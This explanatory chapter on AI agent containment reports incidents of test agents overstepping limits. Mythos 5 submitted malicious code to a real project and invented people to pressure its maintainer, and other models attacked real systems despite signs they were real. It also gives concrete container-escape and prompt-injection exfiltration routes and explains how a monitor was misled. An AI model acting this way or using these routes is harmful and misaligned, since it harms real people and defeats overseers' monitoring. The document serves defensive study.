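AISI's incident began on 25 July, while Anthropic was still investigating its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks. AISI gave the models internet access so they could download tools and so the test would reflect what a human attacker can do. As in the other tests, the filters that normally block cyberattacks were off.

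In ten of the runs, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. Internet access, like OpenAI's package service, connected runs that the testers had meant to keep separate.

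AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. It found no evidence that the tests caused real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases avoiding harm depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

No model escaped the sandbox, as AISI stresses, but the sandbox was partial. Its virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, but nothing comparable protected people on the internet from the agents. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and says it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It now requires a specific reason for giving a test internet access, and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring.

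### Replaying the attack

In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. Long runs don't fit in a model's context, so the testing software periodically replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue from there. A simulator without internet access answered its commands, so the replays couldn't harm anyone.

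They also asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was outside the task. After about four additions, it said yes to both more often than not, but with all 16 it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition therefore reduced attacks far more than information about who would suffer, but did not eliminate them. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an instruction would usually be in the prompt, and that a model might give it less weight in a summary.

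Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that somebody was testing its behaviour.

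Mythos 5 gave bad reasons more often than the other models did for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human who uses an AI coding tool would have the same file.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's investigation, reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and that these actions affected real people and organisations. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic regarded the model's conduct as severe. Anthropic and AISI had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is not fully independent.

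### Operational failure or alignment failure?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents in Irregular's tests "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model in a test). There was a good case for this, because Anthropic had told the models to attack and had wrongly told them that nothing they could reach was real. The models got out through an open connection, so a closed network would have prevented every incident. They kept working on the task they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals of their own. It later added that they had not tried to hide what they did.

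Irregular also says the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it, so the incident reveals little about any particular model. That is a fair point about the models' abilities, but it does not explain why the models involved continued after recognising signs that the site was real.

By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment. It regretted making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements. It now describes two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue a task despite possible harm.

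The best evidence of bias comes from showing other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the run. These copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion in response to only 1% of them. It also became less likely to admit possible harm as the run went on. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to 88% of its answers to the researchers' questions. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero.

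To find out what would have stopped the models, Anthropic edited the transcripts and re-ran them from shortly before a harmful step. The table shows how often each model kept acting against its real target.

| Model | No change | Stronger evidence that the target was real | A direct statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 45% | About 45% | 0% when told that the system was on the public internet |
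| Opus 4.7 | 69% | 67% | 0% when told that access was prohibited |
| Internal research model | 94.5% | Not tested at this point | 0% when its own reasoning began by stating that the target was real |

In the re-runs in the middle column, the added evidence made Mythos 5 much more likely to say that the target might be real, but no less likely to proceed. This suggests that it was not simply mistaken. The last column is more favourable to the models, because a plain statement stopped all three. Even then, Mythos 5 looked for a simulated place to publish its package in 22% of the re-runs. Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the company was real, and its decision depended on whether it had permission.

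AISI's incident is further evidence that operational mistakes alone don't explain the agents' behavior. AISI opened the connection deliberately and does not list a false statement about internet access among the causes. It did find that a mistake in the prompt sometimes led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

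Anthropic had early versions of training tasks for Mythos 5 that were impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. Another version of the model, trained with more tasks designed to teach such limits, showed less biased reasoning. This suggests that training contributed to the problem, though Anthropic did not find a single cause.

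The open connection let the models reach real organisations, and their reasoning explains why they did not stop. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the failure common to all these cases, including OpenAI's, was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

### Why a false statement removes a safeguard

A network block keeps a model away from real targets whatever the model believes. If the block fails, the model may still refuse to attack a real target, but only if it can tell that the target is real. Anthropic mistakenly believed that the network was closed and told the models so. The two safeguards were therefore not independent, because the same error left the connection open and gave the models a reason to ignore it.

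Attacking a simulated company is the right thing to do in a capture-the-flag exercise, but it would be a crime if the company were real. A model that believes it has no internet access can reason that anything it reaches must be simulated, and it may then take signs that a system is real as signs that the simulation is good.

Suppose a model allows a 1% chance that the statement is wrong, then sees something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The chance that the internet is real rises only to about 9%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to about 50%. But designers of these tests often add realistic details on purpose, so a convincing company website may be almost as likely in a simulation, in which case it should hardly change the estimate. Mythos 5 had much more evidence than this, so the false statement explains its early confidence better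 than its later actions.

Training may strengthen the effect. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that this makes its models assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have used the internet at all if the prompt had said clearly which systems they could attack. But the effect of such a statement can fade. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic's researchers reminded it of the limits immediately before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so an instruction at the start might have had little influence by the end.

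A model's false belief that its environment is simulated can also make an external monitor less effective. Anthropic tested whether one of its AI monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning misled it into treating the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

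## How well can current models find a gap in a container?

The models in the Irregular and UK AISI tests could reach real targets without breaking out of a sandbox, because they already had internet access. A test called SandboxEscapeBench measures the separate skill of breaking out. Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and AISI, put a model in a container with a known weakness and tell it to escape. AISI had already published tools for running agents in sandboxes, and it explains that more advanced agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities in those sandboxes.

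### How the test works

Each container runs inside a VM. The flag is a file in the VM's file system, outside the container, and a run succeeds only if the model submits the flag's exact contents. A model that escapes the container is still inside the VM, so it should not endanger the testers' own machines.

Four of the 18 tasks concern orchestration, eight concern the container runtime and its settings, and six concern the kernel. The tasks use several flaws described in earlier sections, such as Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe and the directory handle that runc left open. Marchand and colleagues used only weaknesses with a known exploit, so they could confirm that every task had a solution. They left out flaws in applications and hardware.

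The model can run commands as root in most tasks and without root in the rest, and its container can connect to the VM and the internet. The instructions state the goal without identifying the weakness. They also tell the model that it is helping an ethical security company and may do anything necessary to complete the challenge.

One security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and two others, working independently, mostly agreed to within a point. In the first round, nine models made five attempts at each task. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

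### The first results

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with almost identical results:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Typical weakness | Success of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Settings that give the container too much power over the host | Almost every run |
| 3 | 7 | A known flaw in runc or the kernel, or one capability too many | 40% of runs |
| 4–5 | 5 | Flaws that take research or several stages to exploit | None |

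The 40% is uncertain (95% confidence interval 26% to 56%) because it comes from only about 35 runs per model. The first row follows from the overall results. Both models escaped in about half of all their runs, which is possible only if they nearly always succeeded on the six easiest tasks, which include privileged mode and access to Docker's socket. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 escaping in 18% of its runs.

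Many attempts cost about a dollar. Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Marchand and colleagues warn that this trend is an average over many different weaknesses, and that a model that fails at one budget may succeed at a larger one.

In another test, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 were told what the weakness was, to separate finding a gap from exploiting it. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hint helped both models a lot, which suggests that finding the weakness was the main obstacle early on. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

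A model can also score low because it refuses or stops early. GPT-5.2 was newer than GPT-5 but escaped in only 27% of its runs. In 92% of its failures it stopped before its tokens ran out, and in nearly half of all its runs it wrote something that looked like a refusal, often a request for proof of authorisation. Opus 4.5, by contrast, kept trying until it reached the limit. GPT-5.2's score is therefore weaker evidence of its ability than of its behaviour under these instructions.

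### Mythos Preview solves every public task

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, less than five months after it released Opus 4.5. Marchand and colleagues tested this model and other new ones with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit. Mythos Preview escaped at least once in each of the 18 tasks, including the five that no model had escaped in the first round.

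It failed in 14 of its 90 runs. In all 14, it had broken its own sandbox while trying an exploit and could no longer run commands. Other models also did this:

| Model | Failed runs | Failed runs in which the sandbox had crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

The paper exaggerates the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 by comparing 100% with 56%. The 56% is the share of runs in which Opus 4.5 succeeded (49% in the original results), while the 100% is the share of tasks that Mythos Preview solved at least once in five attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 84% of runs. Its larger token budget may explain some of the improvement, but not all of it, because Opus 4.6 had the same budget and failed more than twice as often.

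Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent from doing anything else. That is reasonable for a test of escape, but for an operator a crash can still be a serious failure of containment. In 18 of the 75 crashes they identified among the newer models, the whole VM stopped responding. On a machine that several customers share, such a crash would stop everyone's containers. This is denial of use, the third of Saltzer and Schroeder's violations.

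The public tasks can no longer show whether a newer model is better than Mythos Preview, although Marchand and colleagues have kept a private set. The tasks also don't cover unknown flaws, but Mythos Preview later found one in the Linux kernel, RefluXFS, and wrote a working exploit for it.

### Four ways out that the designers had missed

While they were developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found that models had escaped in four ways that they had not planned.

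Two came from how the VMs were set up, not from the containers. The software that created the VMs gave them default login details that anyone can look up, and the containers could reach the VMs over the network, so models logged in. The designers turned off password logins and replaced the default key with a random one for each VM.

The other two involved old kernels. To include a particular flaw, the designers had to install a kernel version released before that flaw was fixed, and those versions had other flaws too. In one task, a model used an easier flaw than the intended one. In the other, Opus 4.5 recognised that the kernel was old enough to have Dirty COW and used that instead. To block these routes, the designers removed a vulnerable feature from one kernel and a capability that the other route needed.

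These results may matter more to operators than the scores do. The designers knew a great deal about container escapes, had built each environment around a single weakness, and had a script that proved the weakness could be exploited, but they still overlooked other routes. A containment table based on their account of each sandbox would have omitted those routes, and the models were free to try them.

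The two kernel cases probably overstate the danger to a well-maintained system, because an ordinary operator would not install a kernel from 2016 on purpose. Default passwords and forgotten network routes are more common. OpenAI's o1 model used a similar weakness in 2024, during a different hacking test. According to Marchand and colleagues, it found that the Docker service on the test's host was accessible by mistake and used it to read protected files.

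The designers found the four routes by reading the transcripts of successful escapes. This method cannot reveal a route that no model has used.

### What a high score does not show

Mythos Preview's score of 100% means that a container with known weaknesses of these kinds is unlikely to hold it for long. It does not mean that the model can escape from any container, because the designers put a weakness in every task. Careful configuration and timely software updates would remove most of these weaknesses. The tasks also don't test whether a model can get out of a VM.

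The models had no deadline and no need to hide, and no person or monitor tried to stop them. An operator who noticed the first suspicious commands could have ended many of these runs early. But the agents were simple, and Marchand and colleagues expect that tools such as web search or a lasting memory might improve the agents' results.

Escaping to the host is also only one row of the containment table. *SandboxBench*, a separate collection of 15 challenges, covers other rows too. Eight challenges are about escaping from a container, three are about sending data past a network filter, and four are about finding passwords and keys that the testers have hidden.

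Most importantly, the models were told to escape, so the benchmark measures their ability to do it. It provides little evidence of how often a model would leave a sandbox without being asked.

### How often models leave without being told to

Anthropic writes on its engineering blog that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox. It argues that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions nobody thought to write down. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester had seen Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

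Anthropic built a test called Siren to measure this tendency. It uses 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes, including containers, gVisor and VMs, in more than 1,700 scenarios, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The model gets a routine system administration job, and something outside the sandbox, such as a file, a password or a simulated internet service, would help it finish. The instructions may add pressure, such as a claim that the job is urgent, but they never include a request to leave the sandbox or permission to use what is outside. As in SandboxEscapeBench, a stronger sandbox surrounds the weak one.

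Siren separately counts how often a model reaches outside the sandbox, how often it uses what is there, and how often it does so without a reasonable justification, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Misaligned use was much rarer. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) gives rates of 0.6% to 1.6% for the latest models, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 25.8% for Mythos 5, the model that submitted malicious code to a real project in AISI's test.

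Anthropic had given slightly different figures two weeks earlier, when it released Mythos 5.2. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. These rates are higher than those for misaligned use, probably because they include every use of outside material, justified or not. Both sets of figures show the same large drop.

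Lower ability does not explain the drop. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. Pogorelec also quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results when searching Firefox for vulnerabilities. Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models behave better, but thinks that training them to respect boundaries probably helped. The result also matters for people without access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

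For containment, how often a model reaches outside its sandbox may matter as much as how often it misuses what it finds there. If a model opens a file outside the sandbox, the boundary doesn't hold, even if the model leaves the contents alone. Some of these attempts may be innocent, since an agent looking for a missing file can't always tell where its sandbox is supposed to end.

Anthropic's attempts to reduce the rate support this explanation. Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the instructions described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting weaknesses and the "auto mode" that checks commands before they run. With all three measures, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions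 that these rates don't predict how often models will do this in real work, and that the measures can't replace configuring and repairing the sandbox.

An agent's low inclination to escape gives less protection when a user orders it to break out or a web page contains hidden instructions to do so. In those cases, the agent's ability matters more.

The models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a different set of Anthropic's tests, its automated audits of behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. It could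 make a model more careful than it would be in real work. But in the Irregular tests, the belief that everything was simulated made models more willing to attack, so awareness of a test could also make the measured rates too high.

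## When is it safe to leave one channel open?

A sandbox that lets data in but not out, or out but not in, can be a sound design, depending on what the operator wants to protect. In the 1970s, computer scientists worked out rules for one-way data flow on military computers that held documents at several levels of secrecy.

### Opposite rules for secrecy and integrity

The best-known rules for secrecy come from a model that began with *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973). Every program and file has a level, such as unclassified or secret. A program may read files at its own level or below, and write to files at its own level or above. People usually shorten this to "no reading up, no writing down". The ban on writing down stops a program that has read a secret from copying it into a file that anyone can open.

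In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Ken Biba reversed both rules of Bell and LaPadula's secrecy model, using levels that measure reliability instead of secrecy. A program may read only data at least as reliable as itself, and may write only to data no more reliable than itself. In *Modeling Integrity*, Young writes these rules as i(s) ≤ i(o) for reading and i(o) ≤ i(s) for writing, where i is the integrity level, s is the program and o is the file.

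Suppose a company keeps its accounts on one computer and its public website on another, with a one-way data link between them. The table shows how the link affects the accounts.

| Direction of the link | Can the accounts leak? | Can someone tamper with the accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| Website to accounts | No | Yes, by putting false orders on the website |
| Accounts to website | Yes, if a program publishes the salaries | No |

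The results are reversed for the website. If data flows from the website to the accounts, programs on the accounts computer can read the website's data but can't change it. A one-way link therefore protects the secrecy of the side that receives data and the integrity of the side that sends it. If the company wants both secrecy and integrity for the accounts, the two sets of rules together forbid a link in either direction, and staff who copy orders across by hand become the channel.

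Sandbox B from the photo organiser example follows Biba's rules because the organiser can read the user's files but not change them. It breaks Bell and LaPadula's rules because the organiser can send what it reads to the internet.

Another difference, according to *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes, is that a program can corrupt a file without having read anything, but can't leak a secret it has never read. An operator can therefore protect a secret by keeping it out of the sandbox.

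### A test for one-way flow

Both models classify operations by type, but earlier examples showed that a program can send information by reading. Sandhu notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that rules of this kind don't control covert channels. To address this problem, a later definition is based on what an outsider can observe.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, call the property noninterference. A confined group does not interfere with an outsider if removing everything the group did would leave the outsider's observations unchanged. They model a computer as a machine that changes state with each command and shows each user some output. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

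out(w, u) = out(P(w), u)

Here w is a sequence of commands from all users, P(w) is the same sequence without the confined group's commands, u is an outsider, and out is what u sees at the end. The equation must hold for every outsider and every sequence.

The condition applies in only one direction, so the confined group may watch the outsiders freely. Goguen and Meseguer call a group "invisible" if it can see without being seen. They restate the goal of military secrecy rules as making the users at or above each level invisible to everyone below it. Complete isolation requires the condition to hold in both directions.

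Suppose a package service refuses all uploads but lets its users see which packages are in its cache. If agent A, which is confined, downloads a package, agent B, which is outside the confinement, can then see a package in the cache that would otherwise be missing. A's download changes what B observes, so A interferes with B even though A has only read. OpenAI's agents first noticed one another in July from a similar list.

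Such a channel can carry a lot of information. Suppose agents A and B have agreed on 1,024 packages that nobody else uses. A downloads some of them, and B learns one bit from each package: whether A downloaded it. That makes 1,024 bits, enough for a message of 128 characters at eight bits each.

The test also helps compare remedies. In the table, the registry is the public service that a cache fetches packages from when it doesn't already have them.

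| Design | Can agent B see A's downloads? | Can the registry see them? |
|---|---|---|
| One shared cache | Yes, in the list | Yes, if the package is new to the cache |
| A separate cache for each agent | No | Yes, if the package is new to the cache |
| A fixed collection that the operator copies in advance | No | No |

Even with separate caches, A may still reach B if the registry publishes download counts that B can read. Even with a fixed collection, A could slow the service by downloading heavily, and B might notice the delay. Goguen and Meseguer's model covers only the outputs included in it, so a proof that leaves out timing does not rule out communication through delays.

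Many useful systems also cannot achieve strict noninterference. Purdue University's *Noninterference and nondeducability* gives the example of checking passwords. A login page has to reject wrong guesses, and each rejection reveals a little about the real password. Programmers can specify exceptions, but the notes describe this as too much work for large programs. An AI system whose answers people read also fails the test, because every useful answer changes what its reader sees. An operator then has to ask how much information the open channel can carry and what else the system can access.

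### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three permissions that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A language model receives its user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence, and it can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. If an agent with all three permissions reads an attacker's text, the attacker may be able to make the agent collect private data and send it out.

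Flash's local sandboxes had already separated reading files from using the network. Willison's trifecta has a third condition because he is concerned with agents that work for their users until someone else's text misleads them.

An agent can send data outside by email, but Willison points out that any web request can also carry data, including a request to load an image, and so can a link that the agent offers for the user to click.

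Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule, which also takes its name from an older policy for Chromium. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state (alter something that lasts, such as a file or a booking) or communicate externally.

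An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

Meta's example is Email-Bot, an agent that summarises new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties. A spam email with hidden instructions could make it gather private messages and forward them to the spammer. Removing any one property stops this attack, but some risk remains in each case.

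| Property removed | How Meta would remove it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | Email-Bot reads mail only from trusted senders | Someone takes over a trusted sender's account |
| B | Email-Bot runs in a test environment without sensitive data | Email-Bot sends spam |
| C | Email-Bot writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | The person approves a bad draft, or the message itself leaks data |

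Both risks in the last row have occurred in practice. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a study in which Anthropic inserted one clearly dangerous approval request into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 89% of these requests.

Willison also describes a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. Although the user is about as trusted as a recipient can be, the messages could include images from outside websites, and opening such a message sent those sites a request that could carry data.

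An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session if it does so in a safe order. Meta's example is an agent that browses the web first, then loses its ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. A malicious page may have misled the agent by then, but the agent can no longer send anything out. In the opposite order, the agent would already have private data in its context when it went online.

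### Closing the way out

Willison considers outside communication the easiest of the three permissions to restrict without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that restricts it by letting ChatGPT read stored copies of web pages but not fetch live ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that no live request then leaves the company's network, so an attacker can't receive data through browsing.

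In terms of noninterference, the owner of a malicious website sees the same thing whether or not ChatGPT reads the stored page. Similarly, OpenAI advises administrators to allow a connected app's write actions only if they are confident an attacker can't see the effects.

Lockdown Mode protects secrecy much better than integrity. Hidden instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT's answer wrong. OpenAI warns that data might still get out through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features, or new techniques. The setting doesn't affect Codex's network access.

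Willison reports that a less complete restriction failed in Claude's tool for reading web pages. The agent could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Anthropic intended this to stop the agent from putting private data into an address and then visiting it. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a website could still obtain private data by offering a set of links and recording which one the agent opened. A choice among 26 links carries about 4.7 bits, enough for a letter of the alphabet. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it opens.

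A list of approved destinations can fail too. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, could contact only certain domains, but these included Anthropic's own API. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could make the agent use that API to upload the user's files to the attacker's account.

Better models might eventually make these restrictions less necessary. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code's auto mode in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate was probably below about 0.4%. But the test used only 72 scenarios, and a real attacker can keep inventing new ones. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack through a malicious package that the agent has a good reason to install.

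### Damage that needs only one permission

Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as safe. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that untrusted input combined with the power to change things is harmful even if the agent has no private data. A malicious web page might, for example, cause an agent to delete files. Biba's rules forbid this flow because unreliable data influences something people rely on. Meta corrected the diagram and described the rule as a minimum.

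An agent can do some kinds of damage through a single open channel. The Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's production database needed only permission to change it. The deletion didn't require an outsider to mislead the agent or private data to leave the system. Meta would count write access to a production database as both B and C, but its Rule of Two allows an agent to have both. Willison treats accidental damage as a separate problem from prompt injection, and Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the threats its rule doesn't cover.

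The objection is right, but it is more a reason to add a control than to change the rule. An operator can first limit the agent to the permissions its job requires and redirect risky changes to a copy, then check the remaining permissions for dangerous combinations. An operator who skips the first step could satisfy the Rule of Two and still lose a database.

Both combination rules also assume that the danger comes from an outsider misleading the agent, but nobody misled OpenAI's agents into attacking Hugging Face. Writers on boxing (keeping an AI system safe by restricting its contact with the world) had considered agents that were themselves the threat.

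### An AI that can only answer questions

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examine an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions. They conclude that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Its answers are its only open channel, and a person who trusts a misleading one can take actions for the AI that it could not take itself.

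In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) focused on restricting that channel. He proposed asking only "safe questions", classifying communication by how much information it shares, and using a protocol that prevents steganography, the hiding of one message inside another. A question is less risky if people can check the answer. For example, they could ask which of two drugs to test first, then test both. Yampolskiy assumed that people could control the form of the channel, but claimed only that his protocol "might delay" harm.

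Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, consider the rest of the box as well. They divide containment into seven problems:

- working out what the AI might want and be able to do
- balancing security against usability
- choosing concrete mechanisms
- managing sensitive information, including facts that the AI could use to manipulate people
- dealing with human weaknesses, such as untrained staff who come across the AI's messages
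- setting tripwires, which detect dangerous behaviour and can shut the AI down
- combining different barriers, so that one bug doesn't defeat them all.

They expected researchers to test the AI in a laboratory, where they could disconnect it from the internet and the main open channel would be the researchers. But they argued that disconnection would not stop the AI from falsifying its tests, interfering with monitors or altering the hardware. They saw containment as a temporary way to study an AI safely while making it trustworthy.

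Their list has proved more accurate than their description of the laboratory. OpenAI left its agents partly connected because they needed software packages. Sensitive information also proved to be a problem when those agents drew the wrong conclusion about their scorer from a paper about the test.

### Does a narrow channel help?

A narrow channel can be safer because it limits what an AI can say. Ten yes-or-no answers carry at most 10 bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 messages but too few for a tailored argument or a working program. A page of 3,000 characters can carry up to 24,000 bits. For the strictest level of containment, Babcock and colleagues want communication protocols that provably prevent messages complex enough to manipulate people. A simple channel also gives the AI less software to attack.

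Even a few bits can do harm. If the AI is asked whether to run a program it has written, one wrong "yes" may be enough. Short answers also add up, as the directory names did when OpenAI's agents used them to send messages. A limit therefore has to cover everything the AI sends over its lifetime, including through other copies that can share information with it.

A capable system may also need only one channel to escape. The early evidence comes from text conversations in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, played a boxed AI and tried to persuade another person to let it out. Babcock and colleagues take his experiment as a sign that human weaknesses make containment difficult. But Yudkowsky kept the conversations private, so nobody else can judge which arguments worked.

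OpenAI's package service is better evidence that one opening can be enough. However, it was not narrow in Yampolskiy's sense, because it accepted many kinds of request and could reach the internet itself. The incident therefore shows the danger of a powerful service at the other end of a channel more than the danger of a yes-or-no answer.

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues argue that total containment is impossible in principle. A superintelligent AI might run any program on input as complex as the state of the world, and strict containment would require simulating that program, which they say can't be done. This is a serious problem for a filter that must predict whether an arbitrary action will cause harm, but it matters less for a barrier that blocks a channel whatever the program does, because the barrier doesn't have to predict anything.

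Few operators want an AI that can only answer yes or no. A coding agent's useful output is a program that may be thousands of lines long and that someone intends to run. The operator can't narrow the output channel without giving up the program, so the channel's safety depends on how well people and tests examine the program and on what the program can access when it runs.

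## How can operators find out which channels are really closed?

An operator can't tell what a sandbox blocks from its settings alone. By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if a component is missing, and runc once left open a host directory that no setting mentioned. The operator has to write down how the sandbox should handle each operation, then try each one from inside the sandbox.

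### An inventory and a test for every row

The inventory is a containment table for one sandbox. It should include services the agent can reach through other services. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised operators in August 2026 to consider both direct and indirect access, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The table also needs rows for credentials, because the NCSC counts keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning how far damage could spread.

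It helps to write the inventory from what the job requires instead of copying the sandbox's policy, because a test based on the policy will miss whatever its author forgot. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the surveyed papers relies on an honest policy author, and that none of the papers covers mistakes in writing the policy.

Here is part of an inventory for the photo organiser, in a sandbox that should protect the photos and block the internet:

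| Channel and operation | Intended handling | Test from inside | Check from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a photo | Passed through | Open a test photo | None needed |
| Edit, delete or rename a photo | Redirected | Do each to a test photo | The original has the same contents, name and permissions |
| Send data to the internet | Blocked | Contact a server the user controls | The server received nothing |
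| Look up an internet name | Blocked | Look up a name in a domain the user controls | The domain's name server received no query |

The last two rows are negative tests, which pass only if the action fails. The outside check matters because a program can get an error even though its message left the sandbox, as can happen with a name lookup.

A negative test can also pass for the wrong reason, such as a misspelled server address. The operator should run the same test outside the sandbox, where the connection should succeed.

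To find channels between sandboxes, operators need to test two sandboxes together. Code in one leaves a harmless mark in every place it can reach, such as a package cache, and code in the other looks for those marks. This test could have revealed that OpenAI's package service connected separate runs.

The operator should repeat all these tests after every change, including updates to the kernel, the container software and the list of allowed websites. A routine kernel update made Ubuntu 22.04 vulnerable to old overlay flaws without any change to the sandbox's settings.

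### Testing the overlay itself

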